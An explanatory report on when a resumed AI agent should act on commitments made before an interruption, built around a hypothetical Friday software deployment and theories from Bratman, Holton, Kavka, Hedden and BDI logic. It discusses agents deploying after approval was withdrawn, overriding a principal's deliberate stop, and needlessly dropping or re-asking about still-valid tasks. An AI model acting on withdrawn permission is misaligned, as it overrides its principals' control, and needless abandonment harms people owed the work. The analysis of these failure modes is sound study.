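# When should an agent act on commitments made before an interruption?

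## What happens to a commitment when work is interrupted?

An agent is anything that acts to bring something about, such as a person or a company. In most of what follows, it is a computer program that works on tasks for someone else. Agents commit to doing things later. A program that works for hours or days will often stop between making a commitment and acting on it, because a machine restarts or somebody closes a session. When it starts again, it still has tasks that it took on under earlier conditions. Philosophers and software designers have worked for decades on whether an agent should still carry out such tasks, and the question now comes up routinely because language models run as agents for days at a time.

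In this report, an *intention* is a decision about what to do later that the agent treats as settled unless something reopens it. A *commitment* is any undertaking the agent still holds to, whether its own intention, an assigned task or a promise to someone else. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and an *approval* is the principal's permission for a particular action or class of actions. *Reconsideration* means reopening the question of whether to keep an intention, which may leave the intention unchanged.

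### The Friday deployment

Suppose a software company uses an agent to deploy new versions of its product to the live servers that customers use. On Friday at 17:00, the release manager gives approval to deploy version 2.3 once the tests pass. The tests are still running elsewhere when the agent's machine restarts, and nobody starts the agent again until Monday at 09:00, 64 hours after the approval. The agent then finds the task, the approval and a finished test run with no failures. On a literal reading of Friday's instruction, it should now deploy version 2.3.

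Four things might have happened in the meantime:

- A routine job has added a harmless entry to a server log.
- Someone has found a security flaw in version 2.3.
- The customer for whom the company was hurrying the release has dropped the project and no longer needs it.
- The manager has withdrawn the approval.

The log entry is an irrelevant change because nothing the decision was based on changed between Friday and Monday. Live systems change all the time, so an agent that stopped at every change would never deploy anything.

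The security flaw makes the *facts* stale, because the manager approved a version that everyone took to be safe. The flaw does not cancel the approval by itself, and the manager may not have heard of it. Losing the customer makes the *purpose* stale, although the facts about version 2.3 still hold. Withdrawing the approval makes the *permission* stale, even if the software is flawless and the customer is waiting for it.

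The agent would also have to look in different places to find each of these changes. A flaw may well be listed in a public database that the agent can query. The customer's change of mind may be recorded only in a salesperson's inbox. A withdrawal should be in the system that records approvals, although managers also withdraw approval by telling a colleague in person.

A commitment is stale if it was formed or granted under conditions that *may* no longer hold. It is dead only if the facts, purpose or permission behind it do in fact no longer hold. On Monday at 09:00, before the agent has looked at anything, its commitment is stale in all four cases, though in the log entry case it is still good.

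### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The *BDI agent*, a design from the mid-1980s, names what such an agent has to keep track of: beliefs, desires and intentions, each represented explicitly in the program. Computer scientists took the scheme from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues define the terms with little of their usual psychological meaning. Beliefs are whatever in the program represents the state of the world, even just a variable or a database, and they can be wrong. Desires, or goals, represent the end state wanted. Intentions are the plans the program has committed to. On Friday evening the agent believes that version 2.3 has no known flaw, wants the customer to have the new version, and intends to deploy it when the tests pass.

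Georgeff and colleagues argue that an agent should store its goal as well as its plan. People can recover from a missed train, they write, because they know where they are and remember where they want to get to. Conventional software runs each task "without any memory of why it is being executed". An agent that kept only the line "deploy 2.3 when tests pass" over the weekend would have the same problem. It could read the customer's cancellation on Monday but would have no way to connect it with the task.

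An intention also leaves open how to achieve it. The textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* separates deliberation, which decides what to achieve and yields intentions, from means-ends reasoning, which works out how. If the server chosen on Friday is out of service on Monday, the agent needs another way to deploy but need not reconsider whether to deploy.

Stale facts are a fault in the agent's beliefs, and a stale purpose is a fault in its desires. Permission has no category of its own. A designer can store it as a belief ("the manager has approved this"), but then the program needs another rule that forbids the action if that belief is lost, however attractive the action still looks. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) argues only that beliefs, desires and intentions are necessary, not that they are sufficient, and it notes critics who doubted that they are.

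### Why an interruption is more than a delay

An *interruption* is a period in which the agent neither acts on a task nor observes the world relevant to it. If the machine had not restarted and the tests had simply taken 64 hours, the agent would have experienced only a delay. It would have waited just as long, but it would have kept watching the security bulletins and its messages, so it could conclude more from having noticed nothing than it can after an interruption.

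A little arithmetic makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability that something relevant changed over the weekend, and *d* the probability that the agent would have noticed such a change. Given that it noticed nothing (and leaving false alarms aside), the probability of a change is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%. An agent that watched all weekend, catches nine changes in ten, and saw none can lower its estimate to about 1%. For the agent whose machine was off, *d* is zero, so seeing no change is not evidence and its estimate stays at 10%.

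The BDI designs rely on the opposite assumption. Rao and Georgeff had in mind systems such as one for managing air traffic at Sydney airport, where the wind can shift while the program is still working out a landing sequence. They argued that reconsidering at every step may take too much computation, while sticking to a plan unconditionally may mean missing the objective. They proposed reconsidering less often, on the assumption that the agent can detect potentially significant changes at once. An agent resuming on Monday cannot count on that, because a significant change may have happened on Saturday without leaving a signal for it to find.

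### How a language-model agent carries a task across the gap

A language-model agent consists of a model, which reads and produces text, and the software around it, often called the *harness*, which runs the tools the model calls and feeds each result back to it. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its *context window*. It does not learn Friday's task in any lasting way, so only what is in stored records remains after the weekend.

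Transcripts are the most complete of these. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a widely used coding agent that saves every message, tool call and result to a file as it works. The user can later reopen this saved conversation, called a *session*. According to Anthropic, a resumed session restores any goal that was still active, with its timer reset, and any schedules that have not expired. If the user resumes it from the terminal in certain ways, it also restores the permission mode, which sets what the agent may do without asking. Background monitors do not restart, so an agent that was watching for security bulletins on Friday may resume work on Monday without watching for them. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a test environment for AI research agents, also resumes interrupted runs by rebuilding the message history from the saved transcript. In a rebuilt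 history, Monday's first message directly follows Friday's last, and nothing in the text shows that 64 hours passed between them unless the harness adds the time.

When a transcript outgrows the context window, the usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the transcript with a shorter summary so that the model can continue. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) calls the summary lossy by design and warns that it can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later. Each new summary also covers earlier summaries, so an old instruction may be shortened several times. Anthropic's guide says that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear this way. Friday's approval is an early instruction, and "Deploy 2.3 after tests (approved)" would be a fair summary of it, but that summary omits who approved the deployment, when, and for which customer.

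Developers have tried to preserve more of the information an agent needs to continue its work. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, reports that simply asking the model to summarise its context led to poor continuations, and that requiring a step-by-step chronological account led to better ones. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an append-only log that the harness keeps outside the context window, so that the agent can reread what a summary left out. The log helps with forgotten details but not with stale ones, because it doesn't record what changes during the interruption.

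Memory files are notes that the agent writes for its later sessions. They are shorter than transcripts and easier to carry forward, but they also go out of date, and *StaleBench* (2026) tests whether agents retrieve outdated values from memory. The notes may also have been edited by the time the agent resumes. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and curates the stored memories.

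### How the work stopped

The example has the machine restarting, but work stops in several ways, and they leave the agent with different things to find out.

The simplest interruption is a *pause*, in which someone closes the session between two steps and reopens it later. The agent's records of its own actions are complete, so it only needs to check whether anything has changed in the outside world.

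A *crash* also leaves the agent unsure whether its own last action took effect. If the machine went down while a deployment command was running, version 2.3 may be live, partly installed, or not installed at all. Claude Code does not rerun a tool call that a crash cut off, and it notes unfinished background work in the transcript. In Anthropic's managed service, a new harness resumes from the last event in the log, but an action can take effect without its result being recorded there.

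A *scheduled wake-up* is a planned interruption, but it may not end on time. If a computer is asleep when a task is due, Anthropic's desktop app starts one catch-up run when the computer wakes, for the most recent run missed in the past seven days. Anthropic warns that a task set for 9 am might therefore run at 11 pm, and suggests writing time limits into the instruction. In a Claude Code session, Anthropic explains, a one-time task whose scheduled time has passed does not return when the user resumes the session. Recurring tasks skip missed runs and expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run. Both schedulers apply these rules regardless of whether anyone still wants the task done.

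In a *handover*, a different agent resumes the work. The research system *Forage V2* (2026) first tries to salvage what a failed agent had written to disk, and if that fails, it deploys a replacement with a summary of the earlier work. The article *Long-running Agents* uses Anthropic's comparison to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The new agent inherits a commitment it did not see being made, and it cannot know that the manager hesitated on Friday unless somebody wrote that down.

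A *deliberate stop* by the principal differs from all of these because it may be a message about the task. In Claude Code, pressing the Esc key cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for its next instruction. If the manager had pressed it at 17:20 on Friday, they might have meant "do not ship this", or they might have needed the machine for something else. An agent that treats the stop as a crash and carries on from the end of the log may be overriding the person it works for.

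However, people can also stop an agent deliberately for maintenance, without cancelling or judging its work. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a coding agent ran on its own for tens of hours. The experimenters reset it every hour because, even with compaction, it grew less active and fell into idle loops. Five minutes before each reset, an automatic message told it to update its memory files.

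### Two opposite errors

On Monday, the agent can make the mistake of acting on a commitment that no longer holds, by deploying the flawed version or one that the manager has vetoed. Resuming agents can easily make this mistake because their records all support going ahead. For example, Claude Code's built-in maintenance routine allows irreversible actions such as pushing or deleting only where they continue something that the transcript already authorised. Friday's transcript authorises the deployment, so if the manager withdrew approval on Saturday through another channel, that safeguard would still let the deployment through. The agent can't simply rewind afterwards, either. Claude Code can restore files from snapshots, but Anthropic notes that this doesn't undo actions on remote systems, including deployments.

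The opposite error is to abandon a commitment that still holds or to reopen it needlessly. If only the log entry has changed, an agent that drops the task leaves a customer without a release that everyone still wants, and it may take days for anyone to notice, since a missed deployment triggers no alert. Asking the manager again is a milder error, but it takes up the manager's time, delays the release and disregards whatever weight Friday's decision deserved. These effects add up with repeated interruptions. An agent that reset hourly and reopened the question each time would do so about 64 times between Friday evening and Monday morning.

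## Why should an earlier decision count at all?

The agent that resumes on Monday could ignore Friday's decision and work out what to do from version 2.3, the test results and the customer's needs. It will presumably still choose to deploy if that remains a good idea, and Friday's decision seems a poor reason to deploy if it has become a bad one. The philosopher Donald Davidson held a similar view. He compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given what the agent knows so far, and saw no general reason to act on the intention if that assessment turns out to be wrong.

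Other philosophers think an earlier decision deserves more weight than that. They disagree about why, and an interruption weakens some of their reasons more than others.

### Plans save thought and let others plan

The most influential defence of earlier decisions is Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which he summarised and extended in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He asks why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide at the time. One reason he gives is that deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it when they have to act. Another is that people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions.

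Bratman's example is his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. Having made the plan, he needs to work out how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend, which rules out the afternoon limousine, so he only has to compare a taxi with a bus. His wife can plan to meet him when he lands. He would lose most of these benefits if he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday, so by default he doesn't reconsider. Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, built the same default into a design for a planning program.

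Some kinds of news override the default of keeping to an earlier decision. An agent has to reconsider if it learns that it cannot do what it intended, but it can carry on if it learns of a further reason to do it. Bratman is most interested in the cases between these, which he calls *prima facie triggers*. For example, it is not obvious whether someone on the way to the theatre should reconsider if they find that the tickets cost more than expected, or hear that a string quartet is playing nearby.

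Bratman says the case for reconsidering a decision depends on whether thinking again would change it and, if so, whether the improvement would be worth the trouble. The trouble includes the time spent thinking and also the work of changing other plans, which have usually been built around the decision. Suppose someone has decided to see a play. A concert would be better by five points on some scale, but the trouble of rearranging the evening would subtract eight. The earlier decision then makes it reasonable to go to the play, although it hasn't made the play any better and someone with no plans would reasonably pick the concert.

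### Habits of not reconsidering

People rarely calculate whether reconsidering a plan is worthwhile, and Bratman thinks that anyone who regularly did so would get stuck deliberating about whether to deliberate. People rely on habits instead, so he assesses the habits. A habit of reconsidering in some circumstances and not in others is reasonable if it can be expected to serve the agent's rational desires well enough in the long run. Not reconsidering an intention is reasonable when it comes from such a habit, and if forming the intention was also reasonable, then so is acting on it. An agent can therefore reasonably carry out a plan that it would have dropped had it stopped to think.

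A habit of sticking to earlier decisions should be judged partly by its effect on other people. People are readier to make lunch plans with someone who does not cancel lightly. Someone starting a book also has more reason to put in the early work if they know they will not treat every setback as an excuse to give up.

Bratman saw that this resembles a view in ethics that J. J. C. Smart had attacked. Smart imagined someone who has made a promise to a dying person on a desert island and could now do more good by breaking it. He called it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep the promise merely because promise-keeping is a good rule in general. Bratman responds by limiting what habits can justify. He holds that an agent must reconsider if it is obvious to the agent that it would do better to, even after accounting for the downsides of reconsidering, unless it has a special reason to distrust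 its own judgment.

He suspected that designers of AI systems might not need this limit. They could build in whichever reconsideration policy works best in the long run, without having to give the program a reason to follow it in each case. That assumption was fair for planning programs in 1992, but it is less safe for a language-model agent, which can reason about the policy and the case at hand together, and so might face Smart's problem itself.

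Bratman does not discuss interruptions, but they seem to affect his two arguments differently. A habit of keeping a plan until something triggers reconsideration fails on Monday, as Rao and Georgeff's designs do, because no trigger could have reached the agent while its machine was off. The agent would need a separate habit for resuming, such as checking for triggers first and keeping the plan if it finds none. Checking usually takes less work than reconsidering. For example, the agent can query a list of security flaws without reopening the question of whether the company should release anything this month. The argument from coordination doesn't depend on what the agent observed, because the customer's engineers may have arranged their Monday around the release whether or not the agent was running.

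Agents can also abandon a plan without reconsidering it, and Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's account needs an additional norm for such cases. Something similar happens by accident when compaction leaves a task out of the summary. The resumed agent then drops the task without considering whether to continue it, which is hard to defend as a reasonable habit.

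### Resolutions and temptation

Intentions can also guard against later desires. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton defines a *resolution* as an intention meant, in part, to defeat contrary inclinations the person fears they will have. Someone who decides in the morning to work that evening, knowing they will by then want to do almost anything else, has made a resolution. Dropping a resolution because of the very desire it was meant to defeat is normally weakness of will, whereas switching restaurants on a whim is only fickle. Holton allows exceptions. Someone who resolves to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, would be stubborn to continue.

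Temptation and new information can feel alike, since both make the earlier decision seem mistaken. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the change of mind was predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how people give a reward more weight as it gets closer, so that a small early reward can overtake a larger late one. Suppose a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 0, a reward of 50 due on day 10 is worth about 4.5 and a reward of 100 due on day 15 is worth about 6.3, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. By day 9 they are worth 25 and about 14.3, and the person prefers the smaller. The person has learned nothing new about either reward and could have predicted the switch on day 0.

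New information gives a person something they did not consider when making the earlier decision. Holton says that someone who comes to believe that a resolution rested on a false premise is not weak-willed for revising it, even if the new belief is unreasonable. He makes an exception for beliefs that are rationalisations triggered by the desire the resolution was supposed to defeat. A smoker who concludes, on being offered a cigarette, that the health statistics are exaggerated is probably rationalising in this way.

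Critics doubt that resolutions can withstand temptation. Bales and Handfield (2021) point out that temptation often shifts judgment as well as desire, which threatens the authority of resolutions in general. Holton later described a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to be swayed from doing it. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can undo the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) similarly argues that any reasons a person has for the second intention will not be enough once temptation has made the opposing reasons vivid.

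Holton's argument is about temptation, however, and a weekend without power is not a temptation. Suppose Friday's plan had said to "run the full tests even if the customer is pressing us", and on Monday the customer is pressing. Somebody foresaw this pressure, so on Holton's reasoning the agent should run the tests without reconsidering, whether or not a program can literally be tempted. But nobody resolved on Friday to ignore a security flaw. Holton does not discuss that case, though it would be odd to treat his argument as a reason not to find out what happened over the weekend.

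### Can a decision create its own reason?

The standard objection to giving decisions any weight of their own is *bootstrapping*, which Bratman himself raised. If intending to do something were a reason to do it, anyone could make a pointless action reasonable just by deciding on it.

Holton gives an example in which a resolution seems to create a reason that did not exist before. A young smoker wants to give up soon, and no single cigarette will do her much harm. Refusing this morning's cigarette is reasonable if she has resolved to stop today, but pointless if she has resolved to stop next week. Her health and the pleasure she would get from smoking it are the same in both cases, so the difference seems to come from the resolution alone.

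Holton's reply depends on the difference between reconsidering a resolution and revising it, which Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, also treats as separate questions. A resolution gives the smoker a reason not to reopen the question. Once she has reopened it, her resolution is one consideration among many and may well be outweighed. Holton compares her to people ruled by a perverse god who punishes every correct long division. They could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or avoid long division, which would only be inconvenient. Refusing to reconsider is like avoiding long division. Bratman's solution is similar. He says that intentions supply "framework reasons", which determine which options an agent should weigh, and that the force of these reasons comes from how well planning as a whole serves the agent's desires.

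Both replies work best for someone who has not started to reconsider. Holton thinks that holding firm has to be unreflective, because anyone who is deciding whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. This may be a problem for an agent restarting from notes, which has to reread the task before it can do anything. A language model that reads a plan and works out what to do next can easily start asking whether the plan was a good one. If it does, it will need some other reason to give weight to Friday's decision.

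### The toxin puzzle and resolute choice

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents a hard test for the view that intentions should be stable. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether they have the intention, and if they do, the money will be in their bank account by morning, hours before the time to drink. They need not drink the toxin to receive the money.

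In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person will be paid if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The intention is hard to form because by the afternoon drinking can no longer affect the payment, so they will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. They know this at midnight, and someone who expects to change their mind tomorrow does not intend to drink. Telling themselves "I will drink that toxin" does not help. Kavka concludes that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them. Reasons for acting constrain intentions, much as evidence constrains beliefs.

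Edward McClennen thinks a rational person can win the money. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he recommends *resolute choice*, which means adopting the plan that works out best as a whole and carrying it out even when stopping looks better. In the toxin case, a resolute chooser drinks the toxin, is ill for a day and ends up with the million. A *sophisticated* chooser instead predicts what they will want later and adopts only plans they expect to follow. In his chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice*, McClennen argues that sophisticated choosers can lose money this way. An entrepreneur could offer to act for one of them for a modest fee, and the chooser would accept, although acting for themselves for free would have been better however events turned out.

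Bratman would not drink, because by the afternoon drinking will obviously only hurt, so his limit on habits applies. David Gauthier, quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, is closer to McClennen. Gauthier thinks it can be rational to carry out a commitment when an alternative now looks better, as long as the person still expects to do better than if they had made no commitment. Drinking easily passes that test, since a million dollars and a day's illness is much better than neither.

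Holton thinks the person should not drink if they reconsider, but he is less sure that they should reconsider. The case is too unusual for anyone to have developed a useful habit about it. If most of life worked this way, though, parents would sensibly teach their children never to reconsider. His more realistic example is an exchange of favours. Two neighbours would each benefit from trading help with a heavy job, but one has to help first. If the other is known to reconsider once their own job is done, nobody will help them.

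Whatever the right answer to the puzzle is, the person in it knows at midnight exactly what the afternoon will be like. Resolute choice is a policy of sticking to a plan through circumstances that the plan allowed for, and an agent that has seen nothing all weekend does not know whether it is in those circumstances. McClennen's argument was not about interruptions, but it seems to follow that even a thoroughly resolute agent should check whether Friday's plan allowed for Monday's circumstances before acting on it.

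### If only the present counts

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden argues that rationality does not require an agent's present attitudes to fit its past ones in any particular way. He defends two principles. Under *Synchronicity*, the attitudes an agent ought to have at a time do not directly depend on its attitudes at other times. Under *Impartiality*, an agent's beliefs about its own past or future attitudes should play the same role as its beliefs about other people's. He reasons that being rational means being sensible from one's own perspective, and that this perspective consists of one's present mental state, so the past matters only through its effects on that state.

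Hedden supports this with a story about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. He thinks each duplicate's evidence is enough to determine what it should believe, without settling which duplicate, if either, is the original traveller. Something similar is ordinary practice in software, where an operator can start two agents from one saved transcript.

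Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, extends the approach from belief to action. He argues that an agent's only real options at any moment are the decisions it can make then, so a sequence of actions spread over years cannot be irrational as a whole. He borrows Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who gives $50,000 to left-wing causes, knowing that at sixty he will have become a conservative and will give the same amount to the right. The gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would rather keep all the money than make both gifts. Hedden compares the young man and his older self to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who do badly together although neither has made an irrational choice. He adds that it would be rational for the young man to bind his older self if he could.

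Snedegar argues in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) that norms applying at a single moment are not enough, and that at least one norm runs across time, which is to fill in the details of a partial plan. Ferrero (2014) describes how much stability an agent could have without any special norm in favour of it. If the case for an action looks equally strong at every moment, an agent that responds only to the present will keep the same intention throughout. That explains why an uninterrupted agent rarely wavers. This source of stability helps less after an interruption, because an agent that resumes on Monday may not be able to see what made the case strong on Friday.

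Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, distinguishes the rule "follow through on the plans you made yesterday", which is about the past, from "follow through on the plans you *currently believe* you made yesterday", which is about the agent's present beliefs. Someone like Hedden could accept the second rule, and it is the only one that an agent resuming from records can apply. If someone has edited the agent's notes, or a summary has dropped the words "once the tests pass", the agent will carry out a plan that nobody made. Hedden was not writing about software, but his Impartiality suggests that the agent should trust its own notes about as much as a colleague's handover notes of the same quality.

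### An earlier decision as evidence

An earlier decision can be useful evidence, as a colleague's note can. Hedden thinks people should defer to those they take to be experts, and an agent's earlier self may have been one. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) defends resolutions on similar grounds. A smoker who now thinks that one last cigarette would be fine is disagreeing with their own past judgment, and should take that disagreement into account. This avoids bootstrapping because the decision doesn't have to create a reason, only indicate that the agent looked for one and found it. A decision made by tossing a coin would not indicate this.

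Some made-up numbers show how far this goes. Suppose the people and programs that made Friday's decision get such questions right nine times in ten, while the agent's quick look on Monday is right seven times in ten. If the two disagree, their mistakes are independent, and neither answer was likelier to begin with, the probability that Friday's answer is the correct one is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%.

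That assumes that nothing relevant has changed. If something has, Friday's answer may be no better than a coin toss. When the probability of such a change is *p*, Friday's answer is right with probability 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p*, or 0.9 − 0.4*p*. At a *p* of 10% that is 86%, still well above the accuracy of the quick look. The two are equally accurate only when *p* reaches 50%. On these figures, an unobserved weekend only slightly weakens the evidence from Friday's decision. If the agent learns of a particular change, such as the security flaw, Friday's decision is no evidence about that change, because nobody considered it on Friday.

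The agent may also know less on Monday than it did on Friday. If its summary includes the decision but not the reasons, it can't repeat the original reasoning, which is a reason to defer to Friday's judgment on everything that has probably stayed the same. The assumption that the two judgments' mistakes are independent is doubtful, though, when the same language model made both.

### Work already done

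Carrying out part of a plan can change whether it makes sense to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome supposes that Abraham might reasonably obey or refuse, because the two options are too different to rank. But setting out and then turning back at the foot of the mountain is definitely worse than never setting out, because by then Abraham has badly damaged the trust between him and his son.

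Giving weight to an earlier decision is easy to confuse with honouring *sunk costs*, which means continuing because of what one has already spent. Let *S* be the effort spent so far. Finishing brings a benefit *V* and takes further effort *f*, while stopping brings a benefit *W* and takes effort *u* to clean up. The net benefit is *V* − *f* − *S* for finishing and *W* − *u* − *S* for stopping. Since *S* appears in both, it cannot affect which is larger. Past work can affect the choice by making *f* smaller or *u* larger.

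Suppose a deployment is worth 10 but would cost 12 from scratch, so it was never worth starting. If the machine crashed with most of the servers already on version 2.3, finishing might cost 3 and restoring the old version 4. The net value is now 7 for finishing and −4 for stopping, so the agent should finish. But if the agent has spent nine hours on a guide for a customer who has since cancelled, and nobody else wants the guide, it should not spend a tenth hour on it. An interruption complicates this only because *f* and *u* depend on the situation on Monday, and somebody may have restored the servers on Saturday.

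Sunk costs do motivate people. Holton notes that the suffering someone has endured to resist cigarettes may motivate them to keep resisting, whether or not economists are right to call that irrational. Doody suspects that sunk costs motivate people because they want to tell a flattering story about themselves, in which no effort was wasted. Neither explanation gives a software agent a reason to finish the guide.

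### Intentions, promises and instructions

Most of these arguments are about an agent's own intentions, but Friday's case also involved other kinds of commitment. Suppose the company had promised the customer version 2.3, and the release manager had instructed the agent to deploy it after the tests. The agent had then decided on its own to update the smallest server first.

The agent may drop its decision about the smallest server whenever it finds a better order, but the company cannot drop its promise, because only the customer can release it. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the billionaire's contract forbids the person from promising to drink the toxin, because a promise to someone who would not release them would give them a real reason to drink it. A promise to oneself is little help to most people, because they can release themselves.

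An instruction is different again, because the principal who gave it can withdraw it. None of the philosophers discussed here offers a theory of instructions, so their arguments about intentions need adjustment before they can be applied here. Bratman's habits help agents manage their own decisions. They do not entitle an agent to continue after the manager has said stop, or to treat the withdrawal of approval as a temptation to resist. The agent also may not replace version 2.3 with a newer one because it has thought of a better plan, as it could if the deployment were purely its own idea.

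The commitments can also end separately. If the customer cancels, the company no longer owes them a release, but the manager's instruction stands until the manager withdraws it. The manager may want version 2.3 live for other reasons. If the manager withdraws the instruction while the customer is still waiting, the agent must not deploy, but the company must still keep or renegotiate its promise.

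## When do formal theories let an agent drop an intention?

Bratman describes good habits of reconsideration but doesn't list exactly when an agent may drop an intention. Programmers need stricter rules, and around 1990 computer scientists began to write them in formal logic. They intended the formulas for people who design agents. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, notes that the best-known theory specifies how an agent should behave and isn't a logic for the agent to reason with.

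### Persistent goals

That theory comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*. They define an intention as a special kind of *persistent goal*, which is a goal that the agent keeps until certain conditions hold. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give the definition in a slightly different form. Leaving out one optional part for now, an agent *x* has a persistent goal *p* if

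BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), GOAL(x, ◇p)).

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", ◇ "at some point from now on" and □ "at every point from now on". If *p* is "version 2.3 is live", the three clauses read as follows:

- The agent believes that version 2.3 is not live.
- It wants version 2.3 to be live at some point.
- It goes on wanting this until it believes either that version 2.3 is live or that it never will be.

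Levesque and his co-authors call this commitment "fanatical" because nothing else the agent discovers lets it drop the goal. They define an intention to act as a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that one was doing it. If an agent intends to release version 2.3 but does so only by mistyping some other command, it has not done what it intended.

The optional part is an escape condition, *q*, which makes the goal *relativised*. It adds one more way out to the last clause:

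UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ **BEL(x, ¬q)**, GOAL(x, ◇p)).

The condition *q* is a reason for keeping the goal, and the agent may drop the goal once it believes the reason no longer holds. Usually *q* is a larger goal that the task serves. Suppose the agent wants version 2.3 live, intends to run the deployment for that reason, and finds on Monday that a colleague deployed it on Saturday. Its larger goal has been achieved, so it can drop the intention. Without *q*, it would still have a persistent goal of having run the deployment itself, and would deploy the same version again.

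The escape condition can be almost anything. Levesque and colleagues mention an expiry date as one possibility for commitments that two agents share. A date would suit an agent that has just resumed, because the agent needs only a clock to tell whether it has passed.

### Commitments to someone else

The same device can tie an agent's commitment to its principal's. In Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, a request followed by a confirmation makes the two parties a small team. The agent that confirms is committed to the task relative to the requester's commitment to having it done. If the release manager withdraws the request and the agent learns of this, the agent may drop the task.

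The agent may not drop the task silently, though. Levesque and colleagues explain why with a convoy of two cars, in which one driver leads until the other knows the way home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the other lives, he has to give up the goal of leading him there. If he had only an individual intention, he could then speed away. Under a *joint commitment*, a member who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible acquires a new persistent goal of making sure that both members know. On Monday, then, an agent that finds it can no longer deploy should stop trying and tell the manager.

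A joint commitment also does not end when one member loses track of the other, so an agent that has heard nothing from its manager for 64 hours is still committed. Levesque and his co-authors think this is reasonable because each member can rely on the other to say if the work has become pointless. After an interruption, the agent can rely on this less, because the manager may have sent the message to a session that nobody will reopen.

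### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat intention as a basic attitude rather than defining it in terms of beliefs and goals, so they can vary the rule for dropping an intention without changing what an intention is. They model the future as a tree whose branches are the ways events might go. An outcome is *inevitable* if it happens on every branch and *optional* if it happens on at least one.

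Let φ be "version 2.3 is live", and let *I* stand for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ will come about on every branch. Writing U for "until", the three strategies are:

- **Blind:** I → inevitable (I U BEL(φ)). The agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded.
- **Single-minded:** I → inevitable (I U [BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)]). It also drops the intention if it stops believing that success is possible.
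- **Open-minded:** I → inevitable (I U [BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)]). It keeps the intention only as long as the outcome is still one of its goals.

This "until" would allow an agent to hold an intention forever, so a separate axiom requires it to give up every intention eventually. Other axioms require an agent to have whatever it intends as a goal and to believe its goals are possible. An open-minded agent therefore also drops an intention when it believes success is impossible, because it can't keep the goal. A blind agent has to reject news that conflicts with its intention, and Rao and Georgeff later described it as denying any conflicting change to its beliefs or desires.

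The table shows how the three strategies apply to the Friday deployment, assuming that the agent has learned of each change and wants version 2.3 live only because the customer does. None of the four changes in the original example makes deployment impossible, so the table includes a fifth that does.

| What the agent learns on Monday | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job added a harmless log entry | keeps | keeps | keeps |
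| Version 2.3 has a security flaw | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| The customer no longer wants it | keeps | keeps | drops |
| The manager has withdrawn approval | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Someone has permanently deleted version 2.3 | keeps | drops | drops |

All three agents deploy the flawed version and deploy against the manager's wishes. A designer could change what the open-minded agent does by giving it a different goal, such as "a safe version that the manager approves is live". The formula only links the intention to the goal, so the designer has to decide what should end the goal.

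### What an interruption does to the exit conditions

None of these papers deals with an agent that resumes after a gap, so the following points are inferences from their formulas.

Every exit condition depends on what the agent believes. If someone deletes version 2.3 on Saturday, a single-minded agent that resumes on Monday with Friday's beliefs still believes it can deploy that version. It keeps the intention until it checks, and nothing in the formula requires it to check. It could follow its commitment strategy perfectly and still spend Monday morning on a task that became impossible two days earlier.

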